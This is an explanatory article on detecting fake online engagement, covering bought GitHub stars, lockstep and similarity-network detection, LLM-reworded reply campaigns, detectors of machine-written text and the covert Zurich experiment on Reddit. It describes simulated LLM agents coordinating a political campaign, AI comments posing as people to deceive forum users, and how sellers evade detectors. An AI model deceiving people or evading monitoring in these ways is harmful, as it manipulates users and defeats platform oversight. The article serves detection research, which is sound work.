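| 1% more stars in one month went with | Real stars | Fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Change in real stars the next month | +0.36% | +0.07% |
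| Change in the month after that | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Change in later months | +0.10% | −0.04% |

Fake stars were associated with a small, brief rise in real interest, followed by a decline. The stars did not necessarily cause the decline, because people who buy stars may also neglect their projects, which could reduce interest.

Shen and Sood (2026) avoid this problem with an experiment in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They took 622 new Python packages (pieces of reusable code) with public GitHub repositories and randomly chose 100 to receive extra stars in May 2023. People the researchers knew starred all 100, and 25 of them also received 50 stars each from a seller. By the end, the typical package among those 25 had 69 more stars than the typical package in the control group, and the typical package among the other 75 had 19 more.

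Three months later, the researchers detected no effect on downloads or on developers' activity in the repositories. They concluded that the results reduced but did not remove concerns about fake stars. Only 25 packages had received bought stars, and they received too few to get onto GitHub's trending list. Buying several thousand stars might have a different effect.

StarScout identified 18,617 repositories with bought stars, but few reached a wide audience. Only 78 appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending lists, though the archive covered just five programming languages. Another 229 had published packages, and about 70% of those packages had no dependents in the same registry.

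These findings suggest that a GitHub star helps a project much less than a Yelp star helps a restaurant, perhaps because developers can inspect the code. But some buyers may want something other than users. Startups buy stars partly because investors look at them, and neither study measured whether this attracts investment. The studies also didn't count how many people downloaded malware because of its stars, and a criminal may need only one victim with a lot of cryptocurrency to make a profit.

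### What a seller can do about it

A seller who wants to avoid lockstep detection has to work more slowly, use more accounts or pay for better ones. Beutel and colleagues calculated how this would restrict a seller under example limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, because Facebook kept its real limits secret.

A seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers, for example, could have all the accounts Like the first four Pages at once, because the limit is five. On every later Page, no more than 19 of them could safely act in the same week. The seller could deliver 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes right away, instead of 100,000. Waiting a few months before taking the next order wouldn't help, because each Page has its own time window and the earlier Likes still count. Delivering 1,000 Likes to the fifth customer at 19 a week would take about a year.

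Dividing the work more carefully could give better results. Mathematicians have long studied how many links a two-sided graph can have without containing a group of a given size, and the general problem was still unsolved when the CopyCatch paper appeared.

The seller could also use each account for only four Pages, but would then have to buy 25,000 accounts instead of 1,000. At the 2025 price of eight cents per Facebook phone verification, verifying them would cost at least $2,000 instead of $80. That is still only two cents per Like, so lockstep detection works best alongside checks that make each account harder to obtain.

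Some attackers add random likes as camouflage. If the two accounts in the earlier example each liked another 60 videos at random, their Jaccard similarity would fall from 0.6 to about 0.1. CopyCatch would not be affected, because it ignores the extra likes. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues) presents another method designed to withstand this tactic. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follower links, the method found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing they used services that sell followers.

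Acting slowly or waiting can also help evade detection. He and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which some businesses selling Facebook likes got past such detectors by imitating normal activity and avoiding bursts. On GitHub, they found a repository that looked like an ordinary machine learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. It still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars.

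Cao and colleagues proved that SynchroTrap limits the number of actions on a single target even if an attacker has unlimited accounts. This guarantee means little in practice because, with one-hour windows over a week, their formula gives an upper limit of more than 10⁴⁹ accounts. The results from Facebook are better evidence but ambiguous. The number of accounts caught for fake Page likes and Instagram follows fell after SynchroTrap's first month. The researchers suspected that attackers had run short of accounts or paused their campaigns, but the number would also have fallen if attackers had learned to avoid detection.

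A detector that sellers can evade is still useful if evading it is expensive enough. Someone who would pay $10 to make a video look popular may not pay $250. Slow delivery also makes the product worse, because a musician who wants to look popular in the week of a release has little use for likes that arrive over the following year. And the longer a seller has to keep an account running, the more chances other systems have to catch it.

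Higher costs deter buyers of fake engagement only when it is worth little to them. The Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers gave up the full price of a product for each review. Such reviewers are also hard to catch with lockstep detection. Two reviewers with only two products in common fall below a limit of five shared products, and lowering the limit to two would flag many honest customers who happened to buy the same things.

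## Finding comment campaigns with similarity networks

Lockstep detection also misses accounts that push one message under different posts on different days. These accounts may still resemble one another in smaller ways, such as linking to the same little-known websites, using the same unusual hashtags, or replying to posts that hardly anyone else noticed. A similarity network adds up these resemblances and connects the accounts that have the most in common.

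*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method. It can use any record of behaviour that is comparable between accounts, and it needs no list of known fakes to learn from. In five case studies on Twitter, the researchers compared accounts' identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets or posting times, and found groups that were probably coordinated. The subjects included US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency manipulation.

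### The procedure

1. **Choose a trace.** For comments, this could be the posts that an account replies to, the links or hashtags it uses, or its wording.
2. **Build a vector for each account.** This is a row of numbers that records how often the account used each item, such as each link.
3. **Reduce the weight of common items.** Two accounts that share a link to a major newspaper have little in common.
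4. **Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts.**
5. **Drop the weak links.** Almost any two active accounts have something in common, so without this step nearly everyone would be connected.
6. **Cluster the rest.** Software looks for groups of accounts with many links to one another.
7. **Inspect each group.** A person reads the comments and profiles and decides whether there is a more innocent explanation.

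Researchers make very different choices at each step. Mannocci and colleagues found that studies most often compare reposts, though many compare links, hashtags or text, and some use replies or likes. Some methods also require the actions to be close together in time. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites work that looked for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, by linking accounts that had retweeted a tweet within 10 seconds of its publication.

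Text needs cleaning before software can match it. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts found among posts that X had classified as Japanese. They removed emoji, links, mentions and spaces, and shortened runs of repeated characters. The most common message then accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before cleaning. They flagged 734,173 accounts that mostly posted repeated messages. X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts, so these figures support the method but don't measure its precision.

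*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes an especially strict rule for the fifth step. The researchers compared 49,333 accounts, which form about 1.2 billion possible pairs, and kept only the top 0.001% of connections, at most about 12,000. They did this for five traces, including hashtags, links, vocabulary and images, then merged the results into one network and inspected each connected group by hand.

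### Why rare items count for more

Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 accounts by the posts they replied to. Half the accounts replied to a viral post, and five replied to each of two obscure posts.

| Account | Viral post | First obscure post | Second obscure post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two accounts' numbers for each post, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A and C share one reply, and each vector has a length of √2, so their similarity is 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5. A and B have identical vectors, so their similarity is 1.

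A score of 0.5 makes A and C look fairly similar, but all they share is a reply to a post that half of the accounts replied to. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by multiplying each count by a weight:

ln(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that used the item)

The viral post gets a weight of ln(1,000 ÷ 500) = 0.69, and each obscure post gets ln(1,000 ÷ 5) = 5.30. The similarity of A and C is now:

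0.69² ÷ (0.69² + 5.30²) = 0.48 ÷ 28.55 ≈ 0.02

A and B still score 1. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, which adds 1 to the ratio before taking the logarithm and would give A and C a score of about 0.04.

Even a score of 1 can be a coincidence, because A and B replied to only two posts each. Five accounts replied to the first obscure post. If each also had a 50% chance of replying to the viral one, and replied to nothing else, on average five of the ten pairs would match perfectly without any coordination. Researchers therefore often exclude accounts with very little activity. Silva and colleagues required at least ten posts and ten different items.

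### How much similarity chance can explain

Very active accounts cause the opposite problem, because they use so many popular items that they resemble one another even without coordinating. Silva and colleagues addressed this with a null model, a simulation of what would happen if nobody coordinated. It keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same but shuffles which accounts used which items. The researchers ran 100,000 such comparisons for each combination of activity levels. A pair's p-value is the proportion of these comparisons that produced at least as much similarity as the researchers had observed between the two accounts.

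A fixed cut-off for similarity would flag many people simply for posting a lot. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The typical similarity between unrelated accounts rose from about 0.2 for those that had used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 for those that had used 500.

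Detection was still unreliable with the null model. Silva and colleagues used retweets, hashtags and links to test it on nine influence operations that Twitter had already identified. They measured the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious.

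Clustering can also mislead, because clustering software finds groups even in random data. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) examined 26 known operations and found unusually dense groups in almost every network, whether or not those groups had anything to do with the operation. With all the traces combined, only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical group belonged to the operation, depending on the definition of chance. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate but not evidence of a campaign.

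They also worked out how strong the evidence must be for a group of a given size. Each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for unrelated pairs. One practical test can detect a group of k accounts among n if the average score within the group is above:

√n ÷ (k − 1)

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score above 1, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14. That would be weak evidence for a single pair, but a group of 101 contains 5,050 pairs. A group of 11 needs an average above 10, or a typical p-value of about 0.00002. The formula assumes that the pairs' scores are independent, so real campaigns may be harder to find.

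In theory, combining four independent traces of equal strength would halve the required score. The gain in the real data was smaller, because a typical pair of accounts overlapped on only one or two of the seven traces that Iannucci and colleagues used.

### Fans, activists and breaking news

The main objection to similarity networks, as to lockstep detection, is that honest people also act alike. Fans agree on a hashtag, activists share a list of posts to answer, and a news event sends thousands of strangers to the same article. Mannocci and colleagues classify fandoms and grassroots movements as authentic and harmless coordination. A similarity score can't distinguish these groups from a campaign that hides who runs it.

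A null model removes only some of these false alarms. Silva and colleagues' model accounts for popular items and busy users, but not for shared interests. Fifty birdwatchers who all link to the same few obscure websites could look highly coordinated because those links are rare among users overall.

A better comparison is with ordinary accounts that discuss the same subject at the same time. Iannucci and colleagues cite a study by Pantè and others that added such accounts to the data behind earlier claims that different countries had coordinated their influence operations. With those accounts included, the statistical evidence for the claims disappeared.

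Results also depend on how researchers define normal timing. If they treat any shared timing as suspicious, they will flag people who happen to be awake at the same hours, but if they treat every rush to a viral post as normal, they may miss a campaign that caused the rush. Using the second definition, Iannucci and colleagues found no measurable sign of the known operations in half of the networks. They recovered the most campaign accounts with the simplest definitions, even though these treated some ordinary behaviour as suspicious. They suspected this was partly because of how the datasets had been put together.

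Another approach is to look for signs that the accounts are fake. Birdwatchers may share links, for example, but they have no reason to have created their accounts on the same day. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, searched for groups of accounts that had similar characteristics and promoted similar narratives. On five operations from three countries, their method scored 1.3 to 4.8 times as high with both kinds of evidence as with either alone, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

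### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 1.35 million videos that 362,000 users posted about the US presidential election between August and October 2024. They also collected comments on about 92% of the videos.

The researchers compared accounts by hashtag order, posting time, the websites they linked to, speech, and video images. They also compared video replies to comments, and duets and stitches, which are videos that include part of someone else's. For hashtags and websites, they used TF-IDF and cosine similarity, then kept the 2% of accounts with the strongest connections to other well-connected accounts. The rules for speech and images were stricter, requiring two accounts to have posted matching videos in the same second at least twice.

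| Trace | Suspicious accounts in August | Suspicious accounts in September |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag order | 68 | 68 others |
| Websites | 16 | 33 |
| Posting time | Four groups | Two main groups |
| Speech | 102 | 42 |
| Video images | 67 | The same accounts again |

Manual inspection gave much stronger evidence that these groups were coordinated. All 68 accounts in August's hashtag group had usernames beginning with the same candidate's name, and their videos carried the same watermark. More than a third of those videos had AI-generated voices. In September, the hashtag group posted split-screen videos with political debates on one side and unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making, on the other. The timing network also revealed commercial groups, including one that sold merchandise to both Republicans and Democrats.

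Searching by different traces mostly turned up different accounts, even within what seemed to be the same campaign, so using only one trace would have missed much of the campaign.

Luceri and colleagues found no substantial evidence of coordination in the text of comments, because people who wrote similar things were mostly reacting to the same trending videos. Comparing video replies produced a cluster of very active partisans arguing with their opponents. These partisans didn't post at the same times or repeat the same messages, so the researchers concluded that they were probably sincere. The researchers found nothing suspicious in duets and stitches either.

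Comment campaigns may have been rare in this dataset, or the method may have missed them. The researchers had no list of known fakes to check against. Two people inspected the groups independently and almost always agreed, which makes gross errors less likely. Luceri and colleagues set strict thresholds and described their results as a lower bound. They also found that no single way of dropping weak links worked for every trace.

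### Matching meaning instead of words

"Copypasta" is internet slang for text that people copy and paste in many places. In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, adapts the term to describe messages that a language model rewords for each post. Alethea found at least 400 X accounts that mostly supported the second Trump administration. The accounts posted only replies, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. Replies about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeatedly called her "honest" and "transparent" but varied the rest of the sentence.

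Alethea's software detected the coordination mainly from the accounts' characteristics and posting behaviour. Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates, and many used stolen profile pictures. They posted mainly on weekdays, between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. Each account averaged about one post a day, so a detector that looks for high volume would probably have missed the network. Alethea acknowledged that the varied wording made the wider network harder to find.

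The accounts didn't always agree. When the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein case, some defended the decision and others attacked it. Alethea suspected that the language model was picking up opinions from the wider debate. A search for accounts that all take the same side could therefore miss part of a network.

Matching by meaning can find reworded messages that exact matching misses. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For example, "She gives honest, transparent answers" and "Finally, a press secretary who tells it straight" have no words in common, so a detector that compares words would give them a similarity score of zero. Their embeddings should be fairly close, and cosine similarity can measure how close. With a multilingual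 model, this works even if one of the sentences is in Russian.

Alethea does not say that it found the network this way. The best evidence for the technique comes from *TeleTwin*, by Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026). They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. They then added AI-written campaigns about invented organisations and rumours to their copy of the data, so, unlike most researchers, they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign.

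They created 20 versions of the campaign, with 5 to 20 channels each, and ran several detectors on them. The figures are AUCs, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the detector compared | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting time | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
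| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Reworded posts without distinctive names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts per channel per day: 1.00 | One campaign post per channel per day: 0.87–0.94 |

Matching by meaning found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian. For quieter campaigns, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.94, but ordinary channels so greatly outnumbered the ten campaign channels that the ten most suspicious channels included, on average, one from the campaign at best.

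The detector could catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign only by also flagging 16.6% of the ordinary channels. If all 195 ordinary channels were active, that is about 32 false alarms, so only a fifth of the flagged channels would have been part of the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. Channels that repeated the same news sources, as news aggregators normally do, were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

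Comments would probably be even harder, because a fake commenter may write only a few words and never post again, whereas a Telegram channel publishes many messages.

### Google's system for removing groups of channels

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a Google system for removing whole clusters of video channels. The system requires evidence both that the channels are connected and that they post similar AI-generated material. This should protect individuals who use AI tools to make videos and groups of friends who post at the same time.

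The system finds connected channels using timing and private technical signals, such as how accounts use Google's programming interfaces. A language model then summarises each channel's images, sound and transcripts, and another model assesses the channel from those summaries. The system acts automatically on clear cases and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers.

The published precision and recall figures come from tests of only the part of the system that judges content. For AI-narrated stories, 95% of the violations it flagged were real, and it found 83% of all violations. For AI-generated sexual content, 95% of the violations it flagged were also real, but it found only 68% of them all.

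The system can also clear content without human review. But in tests on the category for violent or shocking material that could harm children, 28% of the content it would have cleared broke the rules.

The operational results are much less detailed. Over six months, the system cut the time needed to confirm a cluster by 32% and to review content by 50%, compared with human reviewers. Mathur and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. The actual error rate could be higher, because some owners of wrongly removed channels may never have appealed.

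The paper does not report how many clusters or channels Google removed, or how many the system missed. It is also unclear how widely Google uses the system. The abstract attributes the successful removals to test data, while the conclusion refers to operational evaluations. The paper usefully describes how a platform can combine these signals, but it isn't evidence that the system has reduced fake engagement on any particular site.

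### Campaigns without a central organiser

Language-model agents may not need anyone to coordinate them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network with 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they met every five rounds to propose strategies, and software combined the most common suggestions into a plan.

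| Measure | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that were of other campaign agents' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | |
| Similarity of the text of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

When the agents knew who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as closely as when they planned together. They repeated or reposted their teammates' posts that had done well. A similarity network could expose such a group even if its members never agreed on a plan.

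The simulation may make detection look easier than it would be on a real site. All ten campaign agents supported the same candidate, while half of the ordinary agents opposed them, so some of the difference in similarity comes from comparing a united group with a divided one. A fairer test would compare the campaign agents with an equally united group of genuine supporters.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis got a very different result in their own simulation. They used a language model to run 100 channels, each based on the posts of a real Telegram channel, and added a campaign. Matching by meaning had identified this type of campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC in the simulation was only about 0.6. It had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels to catch 80% of the campaign ones, and the other detectors also failed.

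The main reason was that the ordinary channels all sounded alike. Even without a campaign, their typical similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the earlier test, which helped hide their messages. Real users are unlikely to become this uniform, since they use different models and many still write for themselves. But reworded campaigns will stand out less as more people rely on AI to write their comments.

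Some simulated channels also started repeating the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector flagged several of these channels as campaign members. The same could happen to real people whom a campaign persuades, because their comments may closely match the fake ones. Investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the accounts' histories and who made the claim first.

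## Telling machine-written comments from human ones

Neither people nor software can reliably tell from the text alone whether a machine wrote a short comment from an unknown source. Readers usually see only the text. Platforms have more information, but their work would be much easier if the text were enough.

### What readers notice

An early test used GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that was tiny by today's standards. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss describes sending 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to a US government consultation on changes to Idaho's Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They made up 55% of all the comments the site received. When the consultation closed, he told the agency about the comments and withdrew them.

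Weiss then paid online workers to tell his comments from the others. He kept only the 108 people who got at least five of six easy examples right, and he offered to double their pay if they did well. They were right 49.6% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. However, Weiss had read 2,082 generated comments and sent only the most coherent half, so the result applies to GPT-2 comments that a person had selected.

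People seem to do little better than chance at telling reviews written by newer models from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 generated by OpenAI's o1. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. Those who knew more about language models or felt more confident did no better.

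In both tests, readers called about two-thirds of the texts human, whether a person or a machine had written them. In Weiss's test, they judged 69% of the generated comments and 67% of the others to be human. In the test by Meng and colleagues, they judged 64% of the generated reviews and 66% of the real ones to be human. A reader's suspicion that a bot wrote something was therefore almost no evidence that one had.

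The clues readers relied on often misled them. Weiss thought typos, capital letters and stray punctuation had led people to mistake real comments for a bot's. One real comment began with "[Insert Comment Here]", probably left over from a campaign's form, and only 29% of readers recognised it as human.

In the 2025 test, the higher a review's star rating, the more likely readers were to call it fake. This helped them catch generated five-star reviews but also made them reject real ones. They were worst at spotting fake complaints, which helps anyone who wants to attack a competitor.

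Meng and colleagues also tested seven language models from early 2025 on the same reviews. The models caught 9% of the fakes on average, compared with 36% for the human readers. The o1 model labelled its own reviews as machine-written in just one of 75 attempts. Newer models may do better, but these results don't justify a platform relying on a chatbot to detect fake reviews.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

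The people in these tests knew that some of the texts were fake. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI comments on people who had not been warned. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted the comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments.

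The anonymous draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's reputation score. Those points came from a site full of real people, so a high score did not show that a person ran the account.

A lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a reader test, because nobody asked the users what they thought, and someone who suspected a bot could have stopped replying. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticised the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls and deleted posts. Those flaws matter more for the draft's main claim, that the AI comments were unusually persuasive, than for whether users noticed that AI wrote them.

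The users had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also had AI guess the age, ethnicity and politics of some of the users the accounts replied to. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

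The researchers replied that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content. The moderators pointed out that they had helped many researchers who asked first.

According to the moderators, the university formally warned the lead researcher but would not block publication, because it considered the risks "minimal" and the findings important. The university then said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that an ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It said the committee now planned to review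 studies more strictly and consult online communities before such experiments. The researchers apologised, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data.

### How detectors work

Most detection software takes one of two approaches. One is to train a classifier. Developers take a language model such as RoBERTa, which converts text into numbers, and fine-tune it (train it further) on texts they have labelled as human or machine-written. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in those examples, which could be vocabulary, punctuation or sentence length.

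The other approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word. After "The delivery was", it might give "fast" a probability of 20% and "glacial" 0.1%. The surprise of a word is −ln(p), where p is its probability, so "fast" scores 1.6 and "glacial" 6.9. The detector averages the surprise over the whole text and flags it if the average is low, because language models tend to choose likely words. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to that average.

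*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) cites a study in which even short restaurant reviews had higher perplexity when humans wrote them than when ChatGPT did. But a difference between the two groups doesn't mean that a detector can classify each text correctly.

Any detector that averages over words is less reliable on short comments. Suppose that the average surprise is 3.5 for words in human comments and 3.0 for words in machine-written ones, and that the surprise of individual words has a standard deviation of 3. Over 20 words, the average has a standard error of 3 ÷ √20 = 0.67, which is larger than the difference between the groups. A detector with its cut-off halfway between them would misjudge about 35% of 20-word comments and about 12% of 200-word comments. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that words are independent of one another,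 which isn't true of real comments.

Short texts also give a trained classifier less evidence. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) examined 100 GPT-2 product reviews that a RoBERTa classifier had mistaken for human ones. Of these, 73 were fluent, and 27 of those were very short, with a median of 24 words. Many honest reviews are just as short. Meng and colleagues found that reviews in a random sample of 1,000 from Amazon averaged 30 words, and about one in ten had fewer than four. If a customer and a comment generator both write "Works great, fast delivery", no analysis of the text can tell them apart.

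### Near-perfect scores on familiar text

Developers often sum up a detector's precision and recall in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 95% and a recall of 50% has an F1 score of 66%.

Schäfer and colleagues generated 78,724 reviews of businesses and services with six language models. For comparison, they used real Google reviews from before 2018, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 70% of the texts, used 15% to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 15%, where its F1 score was 99.98%.

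They then tried the same detector on *RAID* (2024), a benchmark with about 6.2 million machine-written texts from 11 models. As *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) explains, its makers sampled human texts from eight fields, generated machine versions of each, and altered those in 11 ways to make them harder to detect. Schäfer and colleagues used three of the fields and also trained detectors on each of them:

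| Training data | Google reviews | Reddit posts | News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google reviews | 99.98% | 30.39% | 35.55% | 40.58% |
| Reddit posts | 46.25% | 96.71% | 49.29% | 52.85% |
| News | 33.53% | 49.28% | 99.70% | 49.17% |
| Film reviews | 59.74% | 79.78% | 49.30% | 94.93% |
| All four | 99.86% | 95.46% | 99.50% | 95.28% |

The detector trained on Google reviews scored 59 to 70 percentage points lower on unfamiliar text. These scores appear to be averages of the F1 for human texts and the F1 for machine-written ones. If so, a program that labelled every text machine-written would score about 49% on RAID, where machine-written texts greatly outnumber human ones. The detector scored lower than that in all three fields.

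Judging by the published scores for each language model, the detector caught only about 36% of the machine-written Reddit posts and 55% of the film reviews. It caught every film review by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and nearly all of those by the chat version of Mistral, but only about 6% of those by the basic version. Basic models only continue a text, whereas chat models are also trained to follow instructions. The generated Google reviews all came from chat models. The overall scores therefore exaggerate the problem for a site whose fake reviews mostly come from chat models, although the detector still missed more than a quarter of GPT-4's Reddit posts.

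Mislabelling real customers' reviews could do more harm. The detector trained on news labelled every real Google review as machine-written, so a site that used it to decide which reviews to delete would lose all its real ones. The detector trained on film reviews seems to have mislabelled more than half of the real Google reviews.

Training on all four kinds of text raised every score to at least 95%, but this helps only with the kinds of text that developers think to include. *Stay On-Topic* had already found in 2018 that detectors trained on one type of fake restaurant review were not effective against other types.

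Schäfer and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested their detector on reviews from three newer language models that had not been used to train it. It scored at least 99.4%, even on reviews of 20 to 100 words. This suggests that detectors can work on short texts when those texts resemble their training data. However, the new models were given the same kinds of instructions as the old ones, so the detector may have learned to recognise the style those instructions produce. The generated reviews in the main collection also differed from the real ones in obvious ways, with an average of 42 more distinct words and 21 more punctuation marks.

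A live platform can't count on such regularities. Sellers use prompts the detector's developers have never seen, and can change them whenever the platform starts deleting their reviews. Honest customers' writing changes too. Many now use AI to tidy it up, and reviews from before 2018 contain no examples of this.

Reworded reviews are also harder to detect if the detector's training data didn't include any. According to the published scores, the detector trained on film reviews caught about 95% of ordinary generated Google reviews but only about 53% of those the researchers had reworded with paraphrasing software. The detector whose training data included reworded reviews caught all the reworded ones.

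### Social media posts in 22 languages

Most detection research has used long English texts. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) contains 472,097 social media texts in 22 languages from five platforms. People wrote about 58,000 of them, and seven language models each generated roughly as many. Detectors could be fine-tuned effectively on social media posts, but their results depended on which platform the training posts came from.

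A later test shows how much detectors can miss when they have to avoid false alarms. Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, combined two fine-tuned detectors and flagged a text only if one was certain that it was machine-written and the other did not completely rule it out. Both rates below are for texts that the detectors had not seen in training:

| Test data | Machine-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
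|---|---|---|
| News in 11 languages | 74.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiSocial | 49.9% | 1.1% |
| Essays and news in four languages | 98.5% | 5.8% |

The detectors missed half of the machine-written social media posts, even though one had trained on other posts from the same collection. The posts were probably harder to recognise because language models had made them by paraphrasing human posts three times. A less cautious rule would have caught more of them but also flagged more human posts.

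Errors also varied by language. In Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, one of the two detectors had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in earlier tests, so the researchers ignored its confident results for those languages. A platform that used such a detector with the same settings for every language would wrongly flag honest commenters much more often in some languages than in others.

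Macko and colleagues then applied the combined method to real social media posts about claims that fact-checkers had examined. It flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021 and 1.85% from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that language models had written or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

The increase is plausible evidence that people were using AI more, but it is weak evidence about any particular post. The method wrongly flagged about 1% of human posts in MultiSocial, and that error rate could account for every post it flagged in 2021. At the same error rate, about half of the posts flagged in 2023 would also have been written by humans. The researchers treat detections from the earliest years as a baseline that may consist of false positives or machine translations.

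### AI-assisted reviews and paid human ones

Even a perfect detector would show only that software wrote the text, not that the customer or the opinion was fake. Sites differ on whether they allow such text. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reported in late 2024 that Amazon and Trustpilot allowed AI-assisted reviews if they reflected a genuine experience, while Yelp required reviewers to write their own text.

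The woman who had an AI model phrase her opinion of a kettle would therefore have followed Amazon's rules, but she would have broken Yelp's if she had reviewed a restaurant the same way. A reliable detector could help Yelp enforce its rule, though it would not show whether she had eaten there. On Amazon or Trustpilot, a positive result would not show that she had done anything wrong, and deleting her review would make the score less accurate by removing a real customer's opinion.

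Such mistakes would particularly affect people writing in a second language. Some non-native English speakers told reporters that they use AI to make sure their reviews are correct. But Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, said that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn an "Elite" badge, which marks a reviewer as trustworthy. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding a problem, and the text alone can't show which of those people had visited the businesses they reviewed.

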